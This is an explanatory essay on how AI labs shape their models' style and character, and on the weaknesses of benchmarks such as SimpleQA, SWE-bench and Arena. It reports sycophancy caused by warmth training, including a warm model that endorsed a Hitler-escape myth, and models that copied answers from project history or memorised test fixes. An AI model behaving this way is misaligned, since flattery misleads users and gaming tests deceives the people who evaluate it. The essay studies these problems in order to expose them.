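# From benchmark scores to designed character: how AI labs choose the style, tone and length of their models' answers

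## What does it mean to design a model's character?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Two assistants can have similar knowledge and still be very different to talk to, because their developers trained them to answer differently. A model's character is the traits, values and manner that it shows consistently across conversations. Some writers prefer the term "persona" or "personality".

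Suppose a user asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. One assistant replies "Malia and Sasha." Another calls the question wonderful, says that Obama has two remarkable daughters, gives their full names and birthdays, and ends with a smiling emoji and an offer to say more about the family. Both answers are correct, so they would get the same score on a test of correctness.

The question about Obama appears in the grading instructions of a real benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented this benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer, and another language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut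 the collection to 1,000 cleaner questions and told the marker that "only the direct answer matters". Their examples of correct answers include a bare "sasha and malia obama" in lower case, a hedged reply that mentions wanting to double-check, and a short paragraph with both birth dates.

The final score is 2c / (2c + 2i + n), where c counts the correct answers, i the incorrect ones and n the questions the model declined. (This is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted.) Length and warmth don't affect the score, but how often the model declines to answer does. In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and got 35.5% of those right, yet it scored higher, with 34.9 points against 28.3. Many users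 would prefer the model that declines more and errs less. But the formula tends to favour guessing, and Wei and colleagues pointed out that it always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of being right.

### How a developer makes an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

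*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author. Predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument well requires some representation of whoever is speaking, so pre-training produces a system that can continue text in the voice of many characters. A developer can get a crude assistant from this system without further training by writing the prompt as a dialogue with a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

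Post-training turns this text predictor into a dependable assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or existing models write ideal responses to a broad range of requests, and the developer trains the model to predict those responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, answered the same prompt about 2006 with two sentences, one naming Bush and one giving the dates of his two terms.

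Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop: the model responds to a prompt, the system rates the response, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some of these ratings, called reward signals, come from a program that checks a sum or runs code. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answer people would prefer, often using their choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's written account of how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

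Developers learn what users like from user signals, which are data from real use such as thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and return visits. OpenAI examines such data in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model and compare how those users behave. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o also used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Preference leaderboards collect similar judgements in public. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the votes produce a ranking. Unlike a SimpleQA mark, a vote can depend on anything the voter notices.

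Developers add training stages as problems turn up. *Jais 3* (2026), a family of models built around Arabic, began with supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models the chat format and the intended safety behaviour but left them prone to repeating themselves endlessly. A second stage corrected that fault, and a third applied reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check, including mathematics, code and Arabic grammatical analysis.

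### Why style comes late

A base model has no settled style. It will continue a contract in legal prose and a chat log in slang. Its style narrows to one register when the developer trains it on thousands of answers that read as if the same polite, orderly speaker wrote them all. This supervised fine-tuning corrects the model one token at a time, as Lambert explains, whereas reinforcement learning from preferences grades whole responses. Reinforcement learning narrows the style further because length and tone are properties of the whole response.

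Post-training also takes less computation than pre-training. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. Post-training's share of computation has been growing, but it is still the stage where developers can try a change quickly. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training.

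There is direct evidence that models acquire their style late in training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their post-trained versions, token by token. At most positions, both ranked the same token first. The differences were mainly in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and they mattered most near the start of a response. Such findings support the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes the original version, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

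That hypothesis goes too far if it means that post-training changes only style. Lambert rejects it because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to reason at length and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. In the experiments reported in *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training altered weights in the early layers and changed how well the model judged a text, which is also hard to reconcile with a change in style alone.

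The traits that post-training brings out are already present in the pre-trained model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each trait, they had the model write texts that showed the trait and texts that showed its opposite, then took the difference between the average internal activations. This difference is a direction that can be added to the activations as the model writes, to push it towards the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early copies still worked on the finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite direction. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened at the next stage, in which the model learns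 from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training "only tunes" how strongly a persona is expressed. Their evidence covers only small models and four traits, but it fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns many characters in pre-training and post-training selects and refines one of them.

### Surface style, manner and values

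A product property is a quality of the answers that users notice and a developer can set, such as length, tone, formatting or readiness to refuse. Some of these properties are more superficial than others, but discussions of a model's "personality" often don't distinguish them. In February 2025, Lambert's Interconnects post *Character training* described a new version of GPT-4o that used more emoji, had a "chipper" tone and asked more follow-up questions. The emoji are surface style and the chipper tone is manner, but whether the model will tell a user that a plan is bad depends on its values.

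Surface style includes length, formatting and emoji, which an editor could change without altering any claims. Lambert's textbook shows two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model gives one sentence of advice, while a modern one replies with headings, a numbered list and a closing rule of thumb. The modern reply also contains more advice, so style and content are rarely perfectly separate in practice.

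Manner is how warm or direct an answer is. When a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a blunt model and a warm one both recommend practice and rest. The blunt model also tells the user that they will be fine and should stop overthinking it, while the warm one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful.

A model's values, such as honesty and willingness to disagree, show in what it asserts and what it agrees to do. Its manner can vary a great deal while its decision stays the same. In *Lecture 13* of his course, Lambert illustrates this with a small Llama model that he and others trained towards several personalities. When someone asks where to buy steroids, every version refuses, but the sarcastic one jokes about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the poetic one brings in rivers carving stone, and the caring one gently suggests something healthier.

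Training can also change the opinions a model expresses with hardly any change in style. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on opinion-survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100%. The models replied by picking a numbered option, which left little room for style to change. In one Llama model, the Democratic share of the answers that matched either party's majority view ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mix. When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the training data.

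So developers can sometimes change one of the three without changing the others, but not always when they want to. Warmth is the clearest case. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test.

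In the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026), training intended to make a model's manner warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model corrected the user and gave the date of Hitler's suicide in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he did escape, an idea it described as supported by declassified American documents.

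Ibrahim and colleagues had expected a result like this. In the human writing that models learn from, warm language tends to occur with a reluctance to contradict people, so strengthening one may strengthen the other. Marks and colleagues' account leads to much the same prediction, because they argue that each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it. In a control experiment, three of the models were retrained on cold and concise rewrites and made about as many errors as before or fewer, which helps rule out the possibility that any retraining makes models less accurate.

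The same difficulty appears in the changing definition of character training, which is post-training aimed at giving a model chosen traits and a chosen manner. An earlier version of *Product, UX, and Model Character*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF Book, applied the term to the manner of a response "rather than the content". The current version includes values in what such training adjusts.

### Lambert's claim

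In the current version, *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert argues that the problems developers tackle with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's preferences, are "moving beyond the traditional realm of research and optimizing clear, public benchmarks". He sees the emerging work as focused on products and, above all, the model's personality, and he expects it to be used more to capture users' interests than as a safety measure.

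## Why did labs compete on benchmark scores?

The public benchmarks Lambert has in mind mostly consist of tasks with right answers. Engineers at AI labs run them on each new version of a model to find out whether a change helped, and the labs publish the best results.

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, shows why engineers like such tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task starts from a problem that someone reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The fix came with unit tests, small programs that check the code. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, while others confirm that nothing else has broken. The model gets the problem report and the old code but not the tests, and it earns the point only if its own fix passes all of them. Nobody has to read the code to score it, and a lab can repeat the test the next day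 on a slightly different model.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have "a much clearer playbook for it" than for creating meaningful benchmarks. Running the tests also used to be cheap, though it is less so for the newest models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, testing Anthropic's top model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task.

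Scores mattered to funders long before language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a US defence agency's first speech-recognition benchmark, in 1987. The best AI systems did no better on it than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network easily won a contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became the field's "iron rule", under which a new method has to beat the best existing score.

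SWE-bench is one of the benchmarks that labs "love to list" when they release a model, writes Willison (2026) in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Customers pay attention to these scores, and the software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes engineering managers using results from a later version of the test in budget reviews. Journalists follow them too. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) introduced the model as the one that put Anthropic back at the top of the rankings, though only at its costly high-effort setting. On the Chinese business site Huxiu, 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, presented the same launch as strengthening Anthropic's claim to leadership before its stock-market flotation.

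### From MMLU to SWE-bench

For several years the standard headline test was MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% right, and by 2023 GPT-4 got 86.4%. Rein and colleagues then made a harder test, GPQA (2023), with 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, even with web access. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, a stricter selection of those questions.

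The next, harder benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. In its January 2025 paper, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 64.7% in Anthropic's own testing, using tools such as web search, according to a summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has a model do a piece of work instead of answering a question. OpenAI published a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and labs came to report scores on it regularly when they announced models. Brand and Denain, reviewing SWE-bench Verified for the research group Epoch AI, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but noted that it consists of simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

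### When the top models tie

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close to each other, and to the highest score that seems achievable, that it can't show which model is better. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 99.8% and its Opus 4.8 96.7%, which leaves later models little room to score higher.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare it with the uncertainty to expect from a test with n questions:

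R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the uncertainty. If the best model gets 90% and the fifth gets 86% on a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. The same gap on 10,000 questions gives 0.47, or moderate saturation, because a longer test measures the gap more precisely.

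Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, but that count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, while they divide by √n to keep a few very large tests from dominating. Dividing by n instead lowers the index of the 400-question example from 0.86 to 0.05. When they made this change across their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated mostly held. The estimate that nearly half are saturated is therefore loose, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

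Older and smaller tests tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to be sure. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because if a test is valid, models that tie near the maximum score have learned to do the task.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

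In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

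The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it covered. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

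OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. That is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%, so there was very little further progress the test could measure.

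The second problem was contamination, where test questions or their answers had got into the models' training data. The tasks come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, yet the model's written reasoning included the approximate software release that had introduced it.

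OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

Contamination made the problem of faulty grading worse. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name that the description leaves out, so it can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

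That recommendation lasted about five months. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of them unsolvable. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

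If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score about 70%, so the leading models must have passed some broken ones. A model can do that without cheating, because some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the answer from the project's record of past changes. Epoch AI deletes the later part of that record before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

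### One test, several scores

Even a sound test can mislead when labs choose how to run it and which results to publish. Labs also have many tests to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025.

In one week of early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables in their announcements. On a coding test called DeepSWE, the four models scored between 67.4% and 75.4%, and Meta's scored highest. These scores don't reliably rank the models, because no one had run all four under the same conditions. Labs had tested their own models and often taken their rivals' numbers from leaderboards or from one another's announcements.

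The tables disagreed even about an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Meta gave its competitor the higher score on AutomationBench, so labs marking down their rivals can't fully explain the differences. Marie points to differences in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and time limits. In an earlier experiment, researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points by changing only the harness.

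Some variations matter much less. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the others didn't work reliably on their machines. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, and calculates that omitting them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Refusals had a larger effect. Anthropic's safeguards led Claude Fable 5 to refuse 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked at or near the top of independent tests when the older Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but fell significantly in the rankings when testers counted refusals as failures. Both methods are valid because the first measures the service a customer gets and the second measures the model itself.

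The choice of test can also change the rankings. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the coding index and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

### Did the scores measure anything real?

Benchmark scores did reflect ability, at least when the differences between them were large. Tools account for some of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 64.7%, but probably not much of it. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them, according to the same summary of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and had another model read the transcripts and mark as wrong any answer that Mythos Preview had looked up.

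Evidence also comes from outside the tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so no answers could have leaked. They also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models that scored in single figures on Humanity's Last Exam could not have done this.

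Harder tests have also kept appearing. On RiemannBench, which covers research mathematics, Opus 4.8 scored 34%, Mythos Preview 43% and Mythos 5 55%, so the test still separated models that were nearly tied on the olympiad. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists much the same faults as the critics, including Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. He nonetheless credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress, writing that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He notes that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet for everyone.

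A gap of a few points between two leading models is much weaker evidence than a rise of about 57 points on one exam. It may also matter little to the person using the model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects most people to notice no appreciable improvement from Opus 5.5 to the higher-scoring Fable 5.2 in everyday use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

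### The tests that outsiders don't see

Critics call the pursuit of public scores "benchmark maximisation", or "benchmaxxing", which suggests that labs build their models to do well on the tests in their announcements. But Lambert writes in a 2025 Interconnects post that most of the evaluations leading labs use to track post-training are internal. He makes an informed guess, without a count, that a lab is likely to have ten or more of these for every public one.

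He thinks many of the internal tests check that a new version can still handle the common requests the old one handled. Some details of other internal tests occasionally become public. OpenAI says it reports both external and internal benchmarks with each release, and 余 describes an in-house Anthropic test, CVE Rediscovery, in which Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more security flaws than Opus 5.5.

If Lambert is right, "benchmark maximisation" describes only a small part of what labs do. A lab that trained narrowly for a public test would probably see worse results on its internal tests. Labs still work to raise scores, but outsiders can't see most of those scores or check how they were graded.

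Internal tests can cover a model's manner as well as its skills. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, recommends writing tests first and then finding a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that passes them. But Lambert supposes that the vast majority of internal tests measure skills, and he calls character "more of an art than a hill to climb". A lab could therefore stop quoting public benchmarks and still put most of its effort into raising test scores.

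## How much of a preference leaderboard score comes from style?

Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, is the main public ranking in which a model's style can change its score. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the models' names appear count towards the ranking, which helps keep a company's reputation from influencing the results.

Arena's operators first estimated how much style affects scores in August 2024. Their estimates imply that making an answer longer by a typical amount helped about as much as raising the model's rating by 43 points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

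### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would mislead, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each model a strength, β, and relates the strengths of models A and B to the chance that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

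Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, taking into account which opponents each model faced. Two models can be compared even if they never faced each other, as long as a chain of other contests connects them.

Adding the same number to every β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between strengths matter. A leaderboard therefore has to fix one model's score and score the others relative to it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, sets an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

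Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the scale used for chess ratings. If ties are ignored, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of contests, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, so if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests. Critics later argued that Arena had violated this second assumption.

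### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS, the research group that originally ran Arena, looked into style because some of its rankings seemed odd. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* asks why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The method it introduced, style control, adds four terms to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

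The z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the γ coefficients from the votes, and they show how strongly each difference is associated with winning. With these terms included, β estimates how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

Each difference is relative, (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are, for example, the two answers' lengths in tokens. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalized these values to compare the coefficients.

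The coefficient for length was 0.249, far larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If "normalized" has its usual meaning, that each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of one, then 0.249 is the effect of one standard deviation of extra length. In an otherwise even contest, this raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%. That is equivalent to 0.249 × 174, or about 43 rating points. One standard deviation of extra lists adds only about 5 points.

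Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length. The coefficient for lists is then 0.111, more than three times its value when length is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient picks up some of the effect of length.

The adjustment moved some models a long way on the overall leaderboard, where several models could share a rank:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
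|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment for style, the top model kept its rank, but Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve places. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, even though length had the largest coefficient, so the feature that matters most on average can matter less for a particular model.

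### Longer answers may also be better

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length may correlate with quality. On a reasoning question, for example, a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Style control could then attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length.

The regression deals with one version of this problem. Because every model has its own β, a strong model that always writes long answers can't by itself produce a large coefficient for length. The estimate depends on whether the same models do better when their answers are longer than usual for the pairing. But those answers may be longer because the question called for it.

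Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 of Arena's text contests from 2025 using 11 features of the writing, including word count, formatting, hedging and a score for flattery, but no information about what the answers meant. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, the resulting model ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, and the flattery score had no significant effect.

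When Liu looked only at contests between models with similar overall win rates, the accuracy of predicting the winner from style fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent advantage of long answers therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more. Liu's conclusion that formatting "decides the winner" when models are evenly matched is too strong, since 58.5% is only modestly better than guessing. Liu bases it partly on style predicting these contests better than the models' identities did (53%), but identity could hardly have predicted contests selected because the models were similarly strong.

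### Tone, and what Arena adjusts for now

The first version of style control did not account for tone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and the number of emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate each response's tone on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues think is because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

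Those percentages don't account for length or for which models were competing. The regression accounts for both, and in it tone had a much smaller effect. The coefficients ran from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), so emoji on their own don't seem to win votes. Still, adjusting for all these features together lowered the scores of expressive models such as xAI's Grok-3 and raised the score of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

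Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. It found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, but they don't apply to every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

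Arena has since used the same technique for influences other than style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. It found that the answer on the left had an advantage in these votes, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It added a term for each effect to the regression.

Users of another leaderboard, drawn from a different group, showed much the same preference for longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users a second answer beside the one from their current model, with both models' names hidden. Users can skip the comparison before they see the answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

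These are raw percentages, so part of the difference may again come from better models writing more. But users also favoured longer, more heavily formatted and slower answers in Scale AI's regression, which controls for the models' strength. Scale AI suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, though it accepts that the preference for slower answers may have another cause that its regression left out.

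Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, fell from first to fourth after Scale AI's full adjustment for style, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted only for formatting. Scale AI had used the unedited text from OpenAI's API, which often had little formatting, so o3's low rank was partly a result of Scale AI's setup.

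Scale AI's users were mostly casual, with about 60% voting three times or fewer. They were also young and highly educated. Their median age was 31, and 88.6% had been to college. The result therefore supports Arena's finding but doesn't show that the wider public feels the same way.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and promoted the high Arena ranking of one, Maverick. People who tried Maverick elsewhere found it noticeably worse than the ranking suggested. The version ranked on Arena wasn't available to customers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version" there.

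LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to the data-labelling company Surge AI, when someone asked the model the time, it produced several bulleted options with bold text and emoji, and never simply answered. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

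Style control lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd. It had fallen to 35th by the time the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later that month.

A Meta spokesperson called the experimental model "a chat-optimised version" that "also performs well on LM Arena" (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, 2025). In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Zuckerberg said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

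The case suggests that style control accounts for only some of what wins votes. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by three places, but the released model ranked 30 places below the experimental version's original position. The Decoder points out that many of the models had almost the same score, so ranks exaggerate the difference. Even so, tuning for conversation had evidently done more than lengthen the answers and add lists. Tone may explain some of the remaining gap, since Chen and colleagues' broader adjustment also lowered the experimental version. Humour or a readiness to engage, which nobody had included in the regression, may explain some too. The experimental version may also have given better answers to some questions, which the rankings can't rule out.

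### The best of 27

Meta had tested many versions before it chose one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, plus 16 more on the one for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Labs could test these models under codenames, and Arena published scores only for the models the labs later released.

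This arrangement favours labs that test many versions, because every measured score contains some luck. The version with the highest score tends to have been lucky as well as good. Singh and colleagues express this as an inequality in which the expected highest of several measured scores is greater than the expected value of any one of them.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that 27 models are equally strong, and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. (The error after n votes against equal opponents is about 2 × 174/√n, so this corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes.) A standard approximation gives the expected lead of the highest measurement over the true rating:

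10 × Φ⁻¹((27 − 0.375)/(27 + 0.25)) = 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 10 × 2.0 = 20 points

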